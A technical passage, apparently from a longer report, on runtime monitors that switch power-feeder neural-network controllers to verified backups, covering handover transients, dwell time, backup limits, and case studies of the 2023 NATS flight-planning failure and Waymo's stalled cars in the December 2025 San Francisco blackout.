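Bumpless transfer avoids both problems. At the moment of handover, the software sets $I$ to the network's last command minus $Ke$, here 40% − 13% = 27%. The backup's first command is then 40%, and it moves smoothly from there. Alternatively, the software can adjust $I$ continuously while the backup is on standby, so that the backup's output tracks the command in force. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, build the same effect into their system's structure. Each candidate controller computes only the rate at which the command should change, and all of them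 share one integrator that turns this rate into the command, so a switch can change the command's slope but can't make it jump.

A smooth start delays the correction when the network is faulty, because the backup starts from the faulty command. If the network had left the inverters at zero with the voltage at +2.6%, a bumpless backup would also start at zero and take about a minute to reach the 13% that the other version commands at once. Engineers must therefore choose between a jump and a slow correction, and the better choice depends on the fault.

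Memory also complicates the safety proof. The definition of the recoverable region assumes that the backup's action depends only on the plant's state. For a backup with memory, the state has to include $I$, and a region proved for one starting value of $I$ may not hold for another. Droop control has no memory, so this issue doesn't arise in the microgrid proof, though a droop controller's command can still jump.

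If the monitor has some freedom over when to switch, it can switch at a moment when the jump is small. Berrueta and colleagues choose the switching time by weighing how recoverable the state is, how much recovery improves on letting the deployed controller continue, and how much the two controllers' commands differ. They exclude any moment after the system has left the certified tube, even if it later returns.

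A simulation should start each backup with the internal value that the real software would have at handover. A modeler who starts every backup in its steady state unknowingly removes the jump at handover from the results.

### Switching back

A network that gets control back at the edge of the safe range may push the voltage out again at once. Control can then pass back and forth many times an hour, with a transient each time. Damare and colleagues return control to the network only when

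$$h(x) \ge m\eta\,|\dot h(x)|$$

and the state lies inside the admissible box after shrinking it by $m$ steps of the fastest possible movement. Here $h$ is the barrier certificate, $\eta$ the control period and $m$ a number of steps that the designer chooses. If $h$ keeps changing at its current rate, it will stay positive for at least $m$ more steps.

In the earlier example, $h = 9 - e^2$, and a network that pushes the voltage up by 0.2 points a step loses control at +2.8%. Suppose the backup brings the voltage down by 0.05 points a step and the box extends to ±10%, so that only the inequality matters. With $m = 5$, the network regains control at +2.76%, just below where it lost it, and with $m = 20$, it regains control at +2.16%. The distance between the thresholds for losing and regaining control is called hysteresis.

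Even $m = 20$ doesn't guarantee 20 steps before the backup takes over again, because the rule uses $\dot h$ measured under the backup, and the network may move the voltage much faster. If the network resumes pushing the voltage up by 0.2 points a step from +2.16%, it loses control again after four steps. This can't make the plant unsafe, because the forward rule still checks every action, so Damare and colleagues accept a heuristic. They mention a stricter version that uses the fastest change of $h$ anywhere in the box. In the example, that is 4 per step, so even $m = 3$ would require $h \ge 12$. Since $h$ is never above 9, the backup would keep control forever.

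Rapid switching can destabilize a plant even if every controller is stable on its own. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains the remedy in terms of energy: each switch may inject some, and slow switching leaves time for it to dissipate. Hespanha and Morse make this precise. Give each controller an energy function $V$ that falls at a rate of at least $2\lambda_0$ while that controller runs, and suppose a change of controller multiplies the energy by at most $\mu$. After $N$ switches in time $t$,

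$$V(t) \le \mu^{N} e^{-2\lambda_0 t}\, V(0).$$

They allow switching at any rate that satisfies

$$N \le N_0 + \frac{t}{\tau_D}$$

over every interval of length $t$. The average dwell time $\tau_D$ is the average time between switches, and the chatter bound $N_0$ allows for occasional bursts. Substituting the second formula into the first shows that the energy dies away if $\tau_D > \ln\mu/(2\lambda_0)$. For example, if each controller halves the energy every five minutes and a switch can quadruple it, the average has to exceed ten minutes. With $N_0 = 3$ and a $\tau_D$ of ten minutes, the feeder could switch three times in quick succession but no more than nine times in an hour.

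The theorem assumes that every controller stabilizes the plant by itself, which usually hasn't been proven for a neural network. A designer also can't require the network to keep control for a minimum time, since the backup must be able to take over at any moment. The Simplex architecture can still require the backup to keep control for a minimum time.

Hysteresis can produce slow switching without a timer. Hespanha and Morse analyze a supervisor that scores several conventional controllers by the recent prediction errors of the plant models behind them, and changes controller only when the current score is at least $1+\rho$ times the best one. With $n$ controllers and a rate $\lambda$ at which the score forgets old errors, the average dwell time is

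$$\tau_D = \frac{\ln(1+\rho)}{2\lambda n}.$$

With two controllers, a forgetting rate of 0.1 per minute and a margin of 50%, the time between switches is about one minute. Reaching ten minutes through the margin alone would require a score about 55 times the best one, so the designer would do better to lower the forgetting rate.

In the system built by Jäger and colleagues, the backup keeps control for a fixed minimum of 12.45 seconds, the longest time it took to bring the robot back to its path from any state in the region. On a track with sharp corners, their fully trained network averaged 0.730 meters per second alone but strayed 1.375 meters from the path. The Simplex version stayed within 0.708 meters and averaged 0.492 meters per second, almost the same as the backup alone (0.490). The backup covers about 6 meters in 12.45 seconds, and the straights are only 7.5 or 10 meters long, so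 the robot hardly benefited from the network.

They suggest that an average dwell time would let the network run more, but a designer can't simply reuse the fixed figure as the average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* gives a counterexample in which a dwell time guarantees stability as a minimum for every switch but not as an average. Tuning the backup to recover faster also has a drawback. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction*, the backup that recovered fastest on average had a smaller safe region, so the monitor had to take control from the other controller earlier.

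### Latching and recovery deadlines

Some systems use a latching switch, which keeps the backup in control after the first alarm until a person resets it. This prevents rapid switching, but it also means that every false alarm takes the learned controller out of service until the reset. Suppose each of the 200 feeders has a 5.8% chance of a false alarm each day, the rate of Zhang's detector at 95% detection, and the alarms are independent. After 30 days without resets, only about 33 feeders would still be under learned control. A cascade simulation would give very different results for the first and last days of the month, so the modeler has to decide how many feeders have already latched when the first outage occurs.

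A shield that latches into a safe hold could also stop a learned controller before it has had time to adapt and recover. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) simulated a spacecraft whose learned controller works out during flight which actuator has failed and how. Within the range of its training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength. A conventional controller with no information about the fault recovered from none.

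Shojaei replaced the latch with a recovery deadline, so the shield steps in if the controller has not recovered in time. The controller stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught the cases where the controller failed to recover. The deadline comes from conformal calibration, which sets a detector's threshold from known cases. For a feeder, an engineer could record 99 successful recoveries and use the 95th shortest time as the deadline. A new successful recovery would then have at most a 5% chance of taking longer than the deadline, provided it is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

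On a feeder, the deadline must also leave time for the handover. If a fault moves the voltage away from nominal by 0.6 points a minute, the feeder leaves the recoverable region after five minutes, so a 55-second handover has to start by about minute four. The monitor has to switch then even if the calibrated deadline is six minutes. A simulation should therefore use the calibrated deadline or the latest time the handover can start, whichever is earlier.

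### A handover in a few numbers

Cascade simulations often advance in steps of 0.1 seconds, which is too coarse to capture a handover transient that may last 20 milliseconds. The modeler can simulate one handover in fine steps and use a few numbers from it in the large simulation. Grid planners already do this for uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), the battery systems that keep servers running when the grid voltage sags. UPSs have fixed thresholds and no learned controller, but their transfer to batteries and back has the same structure as a handover and a return.

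Weber (2025), in *Power Electronic Reconnecting and Ceasing Load Model*, describes a model called PERC1 that represents only what the grid experiences. When the voltage stays below $V_{cease}$ for a time $T_{cease}$, and a short delay $T_{delay}$ has passed, a fraction $F_{cease}$ of the load disappears from the grid. When the voltage has stayed above $V_{recon}$ for $T_{recon}$, the load ramps back over $T_{ramp}$ seconds until the connected share reaches

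$$1 - F_{cease} + F_{recon}F_{cease},$$

where $F_{recon}$ is the fraction of the lost load that returns. In Weber's illustration, 15 of 20 equal parts of a load drop off and nine of those come back, so the connected share falls to 25% and recovers to 70%.

NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft from the North American grid reliability body, lists typical values from UPS makers and from Equinix, a data center operator:

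| Source of values | Leaves grid below (share of nominal voltage) | After | Returns above | After | Time to ramp back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba | 0.80 | 1.5 s | 0.90 | 3 s | about 10 s |
| Equinix | 0.90 | 0.1 s | 0.95 | 10 s | about 17 s |
| Vertiv | 0.70 | 1 cycle (17 ms) | 0.85 | 5 s | 15 s |
| Eaton, older behavior | 0.70 | 1 ms | 0.90 | 5 s | about 5 s |
| Eaton, with fault ride-through | 0.50 | 1 ms | 0.90 | 0.2 s | about 0.05 s |

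The ramp column required some interpretation. The draft labels every ramp as a rate, but the Vertiv figures are in seconds and Toshiba's also look like times, while those from Equinix and Eaton make sense only as rates. PERC1 takes a time as input, so a modeler who entered the Equinix figure of 0.06 unchanged would bring the load back in 0.06 seconds instead of about 17.

These settings greatly affect the grid. After a deep dip, a 100 MW site with Vertiv's values stays off the grid for 5 seconds and then ramps up over 15 seconds, which is equivalent to losing 100 MW for 12.5 seconds. With Eaton's ride-through values, the equivalent loss lasts less than a quarter of a second.

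The modeler can describe a feeder's handover similarly, by its total delay, the size and duration of the jump in reactive power, the minimum time under the backup, the condition for switching back and the length of the ramp. Detailed models like the one in the *Dynamic Modeling of AI Data Center Load in PSCAD Manual* (2026) from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can supply such numbers. ERCOT's model simulates a UPS moving between bypass, normal and battery modes, with fast and slow reconnection.

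A simulator can misjudge timers shorter than its time step. Texas transmission equipment normally clears a fault in 4 to 7 cycles, or roughly 70 to 120 milliseconds, so a simulator with steps of 0.1 seconds sees the dip for about one step, and rounding determines whether a 20-millisecond timer runs out. PERC1's output also needs a delay of more than four time steps to remain numerically stable, so at 0.1 seconds a step the load would stay on the grid for more than 0.4 seconds after a real UPS had disconnected. It is safer to calculate from the depth and length of the dip whether the timer would have expired, and then change the load directly. Averaging a short spike over a whole step preserves its total but lowers its peak, so the modeler should record the peak separately and test it against any relay that responds to short spikes.

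Simpler models leave out the timing. The electronic component of the composite load model, a standard tool in grid studies, can only drop a load and restore a preset share of it instantly. NERC warns that this component gives optimistic results. Starting January 5, 2026, ERCOT required projects about to begin stability studies to submit a model with reconnection delays, according to its *Large Electronic Load (LEL) Modeling Approach and DWG Survey Document Update* (2025).

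PERC1 has timers but no counter, so it still omits protection that counts voltage dips within a time window. NERC shows a recording of a data center with this kind of protection. The data center rode through the dips from a line fault and the failed attempts to restore the line, then cut its power to zero within about 50 milliseconds. A monitor that latches after several alarms would also need a counter.

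### When the settings are unknown

Planners often don't know a site's trip settings. When the settings of a data center or cryptocurrency mine are in doubt, the default in ERCOT's *Large Load Stability Studies Whitepaper* (2025) is to assume that the load trips if the voltage falls below 0.75 of nominal for 20 milliseconds or longer, and that it does not return during the simulation. In PERC1, this means setting $F_{cease}$ to 1 and $F_{recon}$ to 0. ERCOT took the threshold from an industry curve for the voltage tolerance of computer equipment and finds that field observations generally support it so far. NERC's draft suggests a similar rule with a threshold of 0.7 of nominal.

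The default describes some loads better than others. According to ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads*, mining machines may stop when the voltage drops below about 0.75, while traditional data centers usually keep computing on batteries or generators. The grid loses the load in both cases, so a cascade study that counts every disconnected megawatt as damage would exaggerate the harm from data centers.

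A study with assumed trip settings can also predict losses far larger than ERCOT has observed from the same kind of load. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) describes a study of 3,055 MW of large electronic loads in West Texas, all at their full approved consumption. In the study, a severe fault at one place on the 345 kV network removed between 1,500 and 2,500 MW, depending on the trip settings. The largest loss ERCOT had observed from large electronic loads in one voltage disturbance was 432 MW, partly because the loads were consuming only about 800 MW beforehand. ERCOT adds that no recent fault of this type had struck a place where it would affect many of the loads. The larger figure is reasonable as a warning about a bad event, but not as the expected loss.

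The worst-case assumption for one risk can understate another. A load that trips and never returns produces the largest rise in frequency and voltage, but it also relieves overloaded lines and helps a sagging network recover. ERCOT therefore asks for a second set of simulations in which every large load rides through the dip and keeps drawing power. NERC also recommends simulating both extremes.

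Neither extreme includes the loads reconnecting. If they reconnect quickly while the network is still weak, they can pull the voltage down and trip again. A similar cycle occurs when a learned controller regains control too early. To find such cycles, the modeler has to simulate settings between the extremes, including different reconnection delays and ramps. For a feeder with an unknown handover, the two extremes would be a backup that takes over immediately and one that never does. These bound the damage from failed handovers but include no repeated switching or jumps in the command, so a third set of runs with realistic delays is necessary.

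Better data would reduce the need for defaults. ERCOT (2026) has proposed requiring large loads to submit accurate models of their behavior, with supporting documents and a quality test. As of June 2026, the proposal was still under review.

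## Limits of the backup controller

Even after a timely and smooth handover, the backup can fail and leave the feeder's customers without power. A "verified" backup has been proved safe only for a particular plant model, range of states and network configuration, and only if the sensors report correctly. A cascading failure can violate all of these conditions within minutes.

### What the proof covers

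Damare and colleagues needed a separate barrier certificate for each of their three microgrids, which ranged from grid-connected solar panels to a disconnected system with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. Each added source changes the power equations at the solar inverter, so the solar-only certificate does not apply to the microgrid with a generator. The certificate for the system with a battery is valid only while the battery is discharging.

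The equations don't include customer loads. Damare and colleagues imitated changing loads by varying the power that the sources aim to deliver. That is reasonable for gradual changes, but air-conditioner motors that stall during a voltage dip suddenly draw much more current, and a feeder may have hundreds of these motors on a hot evening.

The experiments changed the configuration only while the learned controller was in control. When Damare and colleagues disconnected the diesel generator mid-run, the neural network kept the voltage within its target band, and the voltage settled 0.114% lower. A network trained on the solar-only microgrid also worked with the generator connected, although its average error was 4.7 times as large. A learned controller can therefore keep working, with some loss of accuracy, in a configuration where the backup has no valid proof. The monitor has the same problem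 as the backup, because it keeps using the old certificate unless engineers have prepared a new one and a signal makes the monitor load it.

### Backup success as a function of network state

The five-condition machine has a condition for an overwhelmed backup, and a simulation needs a rule for when a feeder enters it. On the hypothetical utility, let $V$ be the deviation of the transmission voltage from nominal and $d$ the voltage drop between the substation and the last customer, both in percentage points. Suppose the backup can raise the voltage by at most 10 points, 8 from four tap steps and 2 from the inverters. The last customer's voltage must stay above −5%, so the backup copes only if

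$$V - d + 10 \ge -5, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad d \le 15 + V.$$

The cascade can change every term in this condition:

| Feeder's situation | Voltage drop $d$ | Most the backup can add | Lowest $V$ it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot evening, feeder intact | 9 | 10 | −6 |
| Also carrying part of a neighbor's load | 11 | 10 | −4 |
| Intact, but inverters tripped in a voltage dip | 9 | 8 | −4 |

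If line trips lower the transmission voltage to 5% below nominal, the same backup software succeeds on the intact feeders but fails on the other two kinds.

Feeders also differ in length and load. If $d$ is normally distributed across the 200 feeders, with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, 98% of backups cope at $V=-4$, 84% at −5, 50% at −6 and 16% at −7. On a healthy network, close to 100% would cope.

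Overall coverage is this share, $s(V)$, times the probability that the backup acts in time. For a drift of 0.6 points a minute and a 55-second handover, that probability was 70%, so overall coverage is about 59% at −5 and 11% at −7. Multiplying the two factors is valid only if a low transmission voltage doesn't also make the fault worse or the detector slower. Otherwise, the modeler has to measure them together.

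For a real feeder, the modeler can run the backup alone in a detailed simulator at many combinations of transmission voltage, load and configuration, and store the results in a table for the cascade simulation. Ten open-or-closed switches already give 1,024 configurations, so the table has to summarize them by a few quantities such as $d$ and the available lift. The simulation should check the table at the handover and again after every later trip, because the next line outage can overwhelm a feeder that has been running safely on its backup for ten minutes. The later checks would still be needed even with certificates for all 1,024 configurations, because each trip changes the recoverable region.

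### What the two controllers share

In the microgrid experiment, the neural network ran on a computer outside the simulator and communicated with it over a network link. The backup and the switch ran inside the simulator, so a broken link would have disabled only the learned controller. However, both controllers read the same two current measurements. A faulty sensor would therefore give both of them wrong measurements, and a monitor that relies on that sensor would evaluate the certificate at the wrong state.

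Suppose a share $q$ of the learned controller's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, and the backup succeeds at rate $s$ in the rest. The overall success rate is then

$$(1-q)\,s.$$

If the backup succeeds in 99% of bench tests, but a fifth of the learned controller's failures come from a voltage sensor that the backup also needs, the backup will succeed in about 79% of fallbacks in service. A simulation can represent this by modeling the sensor, the communication link, the power supply and any shared software as separate components that can fail, and making both controllers depend on them.

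Software shared by a primary system and its backup caused the UK air traffic failure of August 28, 2023, which involved no learned controller. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes a program that reads airlines' flight plans and extracts the part of each route in UK airspace. NATS, the air traffic control company, ran primary and secondary copies with separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but both used the same software on the same type of hardware.

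At 8:32 that morning, the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and searched for the exit point. It rejected the first two candidates because they did not appear in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. This match placed the flight's exit from the UK long before its entry, so the program shut itself down to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The secondary copy took over, processed the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

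The software had processed more than 15 million plans, so a success rate estimated from its history would have been almost perfect. NATS and the supplier told the review that the backup was mainly for hardware failures and broken connections. A test that cut the primary's power would have shown the backup working as intended. The 2018 version of the software had a check that would have sent the unusual plan to a person and continued with the others, but the supplier's 2021 rewrite left that check out of both the primary and the backup.

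Restarting didn't help either. The system that delivered the plans kept each one at the front of its queue until it received confirmation that the plan had been processed, so every time engineers reconnected the program, it received the same plan and shut down again. A simulation that gives each failed unit a random repair time would miss this, because no restart could succeed until somebody removed the plan. Engineers took almost six hours to restore automatic processing, partly because they waited four hours to contact the supplier, which then found the solution in about half an hour.

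For the utility, a droop controller written separately from the neural network avoids the most obvious version of this problem. But if both receive their measurements through the same program, one malformed message could still stop that program and cut off both.

### Backups as queues

After both copies stopped, the remaining backup was people typing in flight plans. They could process about 60 an hour, while 700 to 800 arrive in a typical busy hour. Backups that depend on people, or on any other pooled resource, have a limit of this kind, and a simulation can treat them as a queue. If requests arrive at rate $\lambda$ and the backup serves them at rate $\mu$, the backlog after time $t$ is

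$$Q(t) = Q_0 + (\lambda-\mu)\,t \qquad \text{while } \lambda > \mu,$$

where $Q_0$ is the backlog at the start. A new request waits about $Q/\mu$. When arrivals fall to a lower rate $\lambda'$, the backlog takes $Q/(\mu-\lambda')$ to clear.

Suppose each handover on the utility's feeders needs an operator's confirmation, which takes three minutes, and four operators are on duty. They can confirm 80 handovers an hour. On an ordinary day, the roughly 12 false alarms take 36 minutes of operator time. On the hot evening, all 200 monitors raise an alarm over ten minutes, a rate of 1,200 an hour. The backlog reaches about 187 handovers, and the operators need another 140 minutes to clear it.

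Most of the confirmations come too late. If the voltage drifts by 0.2 points a minute, a feeder leaves the recoverable region after 15 minutes. Even if every alarm comes the moment the fault begins and the operators answer in order, they reach only about 20 feeders in time. They spend the rest of the evening confirming handovers for feeders that are already lost. If they skipped those, they could save about 32 feeders. The model should include the order in which operators answer alarms and the waiting time, which adds to the handover delay $d$ in the earlier formula for acting in time.

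The backlog formula ignores randomness, so it gives no queue until $\lambda$ exceeds $\mu$, but real queues form earlier. For a single operator with random arrivals and service times, the average time from request to completion is $1/(\mu-\lambda)$. If the operator can serve 20 requests an hour, this average is 6 minutes when 10 requests arrive per hour and 30 minutes when 18 do.

NATS had two ways to cope with the gap between 800 and 60. Its controllers' system held flight data for the next four hours, which delayed the effect of the failure until the data ran out at 12:32. NATS also cut the arrival rate by limiting departures to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then to 60 at 12:30, which matched the typing rate, and later to 30. The review found no safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, but it estimates that more than 700,000 people were affected and that the cost was £75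 million to £100 million. In a cascade study, this fallback would get a perfect score for safety but a very poor one for service lost.

NATS estimated that matching 80% of the automatic capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff, cost £10.75 million a year, and introduce more typing errors. The review panel agreed that this was not worthwhile.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

The driving software in Waymo's robotaxis relies heavily on neural networks. When the software is uncertain, a car can request help from a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these remote assistants don't drive the car. They answer specific questions, and the software can accept or reject their advice. While a car waits for an answer, its fallback is often to stand still.

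On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together the two filings give this sequence:

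| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Waymo detects the first dark signals; its cars cross them without notable trouble for hours | Waymo |
| 2:20 PM | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
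| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives the largest number of incident reports | SFMTA |

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops in the area that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and the rest needed manual retrieval. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's own crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two. KQED also gives the 1,593 as a number of vehicles, but only 829 were in the area, so it must be the number of stops, nearly two per vehicle.

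Waymo cautions that some of these stops came from congestion, other drivers' erratic behavior or routine events such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle, rather than from dark signals. It also says that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. The figure is therefore an upper bound on the stops due to the backlog. The harm can't be estimated from it, because Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

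The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, immobilized Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline was also overloaded, along with the first queue. SFMTA warns that its records undercount the incidents and that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the outage. The city also documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, twice as many as Waymo knew of.

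Some of the trouble came before the surge. The car at the substation was in the way at 2:20 PM, and dispatchers began calling the hotline at about 3 PM, two hours before Waymo noticed an unusual number of requests. A model with only the confirmation queue would therefore miss part of what happened. Reports peaked after Waymo suspended service, as the queue model predicts, since stopping arrivals doesn't remove the cars already stuck. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's staff explained the timing of the suspension at a city hearing by saying that the power company's estimates for restoring service had been too optimistic and that Waymo wanted to let riders already on their way finish their trips.

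A car standing in an intersection can block an ambulance or another robotaxi, but the safety proof for a braking backup normally counts a stopped car as a success because it hits nothing. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some of the stuck cars were blocking others, so clearing the jam might have required freeing particular cars first. He has pushed for a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stopped state, and he suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

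### How many cars get stuck

Nobody outside Waymo can calibrate the queue. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, but Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed how often assistants step in. The structure of the queue is still informative, because a waiting car sends no further requests. The backlog can't grow forever, as it does in the simple formula. If $N$ cars are in the area, each drives for an average time $Z$ between requests, and the assistants serve $\mu$ requests per minute, then the number waiting settles near

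$$N - \mu Z,$$

or near zero if $\mu Z$ is larger than $N$.

Suppose 600 cars rely on assistants who can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks once every 30 minutes, the assistants receive at most 20 requests a minute and can answer them all. If dark signals make each car ask every 5 minutes, the assistants can keep only 200 cars moving, and about 400 wait for roughly ten minutes each. These inputs are invented, but realistic ones would also produce a sharp change from keeping up to long waits. This may explain why the cars had little trouble with the confirmation system for five hours and then a great deal within one hour.

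By the same formula, Waymo would have to triple its capacity to 120 requests a minute to keep all 600 cars moving by hiring alone. Cutting requests to one per car every 15 minutes would do the same with no new staff. Waymo mainly chose the second approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests, and it has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. It would not commit to linking its software to the city's messages telling companies to avoid an emergency area. A state law requires that, by July 1, 2026, first responders be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

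The fixes were specific to dark signals, and other events have since stranded cars. Heavy traffic after the July 4, 2026 fireworks trapped dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the mayor's complaint that the cars had blocked key streets and his request for state rules on such events. In November, Waymo paused service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Five days later, it stopped all service in the city before the next storms arrived, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Stopping early keeps $N$ near zero, so almost no cars can get stuck, but the city loses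 the whole service even if the storm turns out to be harmless.

### A price on human attention

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated power-grid competition in which asking a person for help used up a limited resource. Software agents ran part of a standard 118-bus test grid through 24 simulated weeks in five-minute steps. An opponent disconnected a line about once a day, and a scenario failed as soon as any customer lost supply. Agents could warn a human operator of coming trouble, but had to name which of three regions it would affect.

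Each warning used up part of an attention budget $\alpha$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent sends a warning} \\ \min(3,\; \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

There are 288 steps in a day, so an agent needs 16 hours to regain what it uses on one warning, and it can never send more than three in quick succession. With less than one unit left, it can't send any.

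A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Later than that, the operator has no time to study the problem, and earlier warnings are too vague. With a lead time of $\ell$ minutes, it scored

$$100\left(1-\frac{|35-\ell|}{25}\right)F,$$

where $F$ is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. A scenario without a failure scored 100, and a failure without a valid warning scored −200. These points made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest. A false alarm cost no points directly, only budget that the agent might need later.

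The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner, which used a neural network to search for sequences of corrective actions, gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures. The runner-up, which relied mostly on rules and simulation, gave one in four of its eight. The winner sent fewer warnings, 0.63 a day against 0.78, and had less than one unit of budget left 1.5% of the time, against 10% for the runner-up. In several of the failures without a valid warning, a line attack brought the grid down within about ten minutes, so even a perfect detector reacting to the attack would have been too late.

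Marot and colleagues tested a simple alarm rule, which reacts to an overload while a line is out, on two controllers that both failed in all 24 scenarios of a separate test. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 scenarios with a controller that did nothing, but in only 10 with a better controller that took corrective action. The second count was lower because the rule used up alarm budget on overloads that the controller then fixed, and because the remaining failures had more complicated causes. A rule that also simulated the next line loss raised the counts to 21 and 13, respectively. A modeler therefore can't measure a detector's miss rate on a weak controller and reuse it for a strong one.

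The simulated operator never acts, so a grid collapses even after a valid warning. The competition therefore measures whether a request for help comes at a useful time, but does not model the operator's chance of saving the grid. The budget is also an assumption, since the researchers chose its size without measuring real operators. When many units need help at once, a budget blocks the excess requests, whereas a queue would delay them. The utility's 12 false alarms a day would use up eight operators' budgets before any real fault. On the hot evening, four operators with full budgets would receive at most 12 of the 200 alarms.

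## Many controllers switching at the same time

Four operators can confirm the 12 false alarms of an ordinary day, but not 200 alarms in ten minutes. A feeder can have the same average alarm rate in both cases, but in the second, the feeders switch to their backups together instead of one by one.

### Why copies switch together

The utility's 200 feeders all run the same neural network, detector and threshold. If two feeders have the same readings, their detectors compute the same score and their monitors switch at the same step. Each feeder has its own customers, so the readings never match exactly, but many readings come from shared sources, such as the transmission voltage, the temperature and the weather forecast.

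Copies also share flaws. If a load pattern is missing from the training data, no copy has been trained on it. Even if the utility trained a separate network for each feeder from different random starting values, all of them would learn from the same incomplete data. A bad software update can reach every feeder on the same night, and a single unusual input can stop every copy, as one flight plan did in the UK air traffic failure.

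A handover on one feeder can also trigger handovers on others, because it shifts the transmission voltage and therefore the readings on the other 199. A simulation that includes the shared weather and the shared flaws can still miss this effect.

### Three models of dependence

Suppose each feeder has a probability $p$ of 6% of switching to its backup on any given day, which is roughly the false alarm rate of Zhang's detector at 95% detection. The simplest model treats the $N = 200$ feeders as independent. The number that switch in a day, $K$, then has

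$$E[K] = Np = 12, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(K) = \sqrt{Np(1-p)} \approx 3.4.$$

In this model, nearly every day has between 5 and 19 handovers, and a day with 30 or more would occur about once in 700 years. An engineer who used the model to size the operators' queue would see no reason to plan for 200.

The beta-factor model, long used in nuclear safety analysis, assigns a fixed share $\beta$ of each unit's switching probability to events that hit every unit. With $\beta$ = 10%, the probability that all 200 feeders switch on the same day is

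$$\beta p = 0.1 \times 0.06 = 0.006,$$

or about once in 167 days. On other days, each feeder switches on its own with a probability of about 5.4%, so roughly 11 do. The average is still 12 a day, with 1.2 from the common events and 10.8 from individual ones, but the standard deviation rises from 3.4 to 15.

A short trial would probably miss the common events. The chance of seeing none is 83% in a month and 11% in a full year. Even a year without one is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a $\beta$ of up to about 14%. During that year, the utility would see about 11 handovers a day, with the scatter expected from independent feeders.

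The weakness of the beta-factor model is that an event hits either every unit or only one. A simple variant lets each common event hit each feeder with some probability, say one half. To keep the average the same, the events must then occur about every 83 days, and each makes about 100 feeders switch.

The remaining model has a shared stress variable that affects every detector's score. Let $Z$ be the day's stress, such as how hot the evening is, and $\epsilon_i$ whatever is peculiar to feeder $i$, both following the standard bell curve. The score is

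$$S_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon_i,$$

and the feeder switches when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The number $\rho$ is the share of the score's variance that comes from the common stress. For a 6% switching probability, $\tau$ has to be 1.555. If the day's stress is known, the feeders are independent again, and each switches with probability

$$p(Z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\rho}\,Z - \tau}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right),$$

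where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. With $\rho$ = 0.3, about 6 feeders switch on an average day. At $Z=2$, a level that the stress exceeds on about eight days a year, 58 feeders switch. At $Z=3$, which it exceeds about once in two years, 108 do.

| Model | Average handovers per day | Standard deviation | At least 50 in a day | All 200 in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | 3.4 | Practically never | Practically never |
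| Beta-factor, $\beta$ = 10% | 12 | 15.0 | Once in 167 days | Once in 167 days |
| Shared stress, $\rho$ = 0.3 | 12 | 15.7 | About once in 28 days | Practically never |

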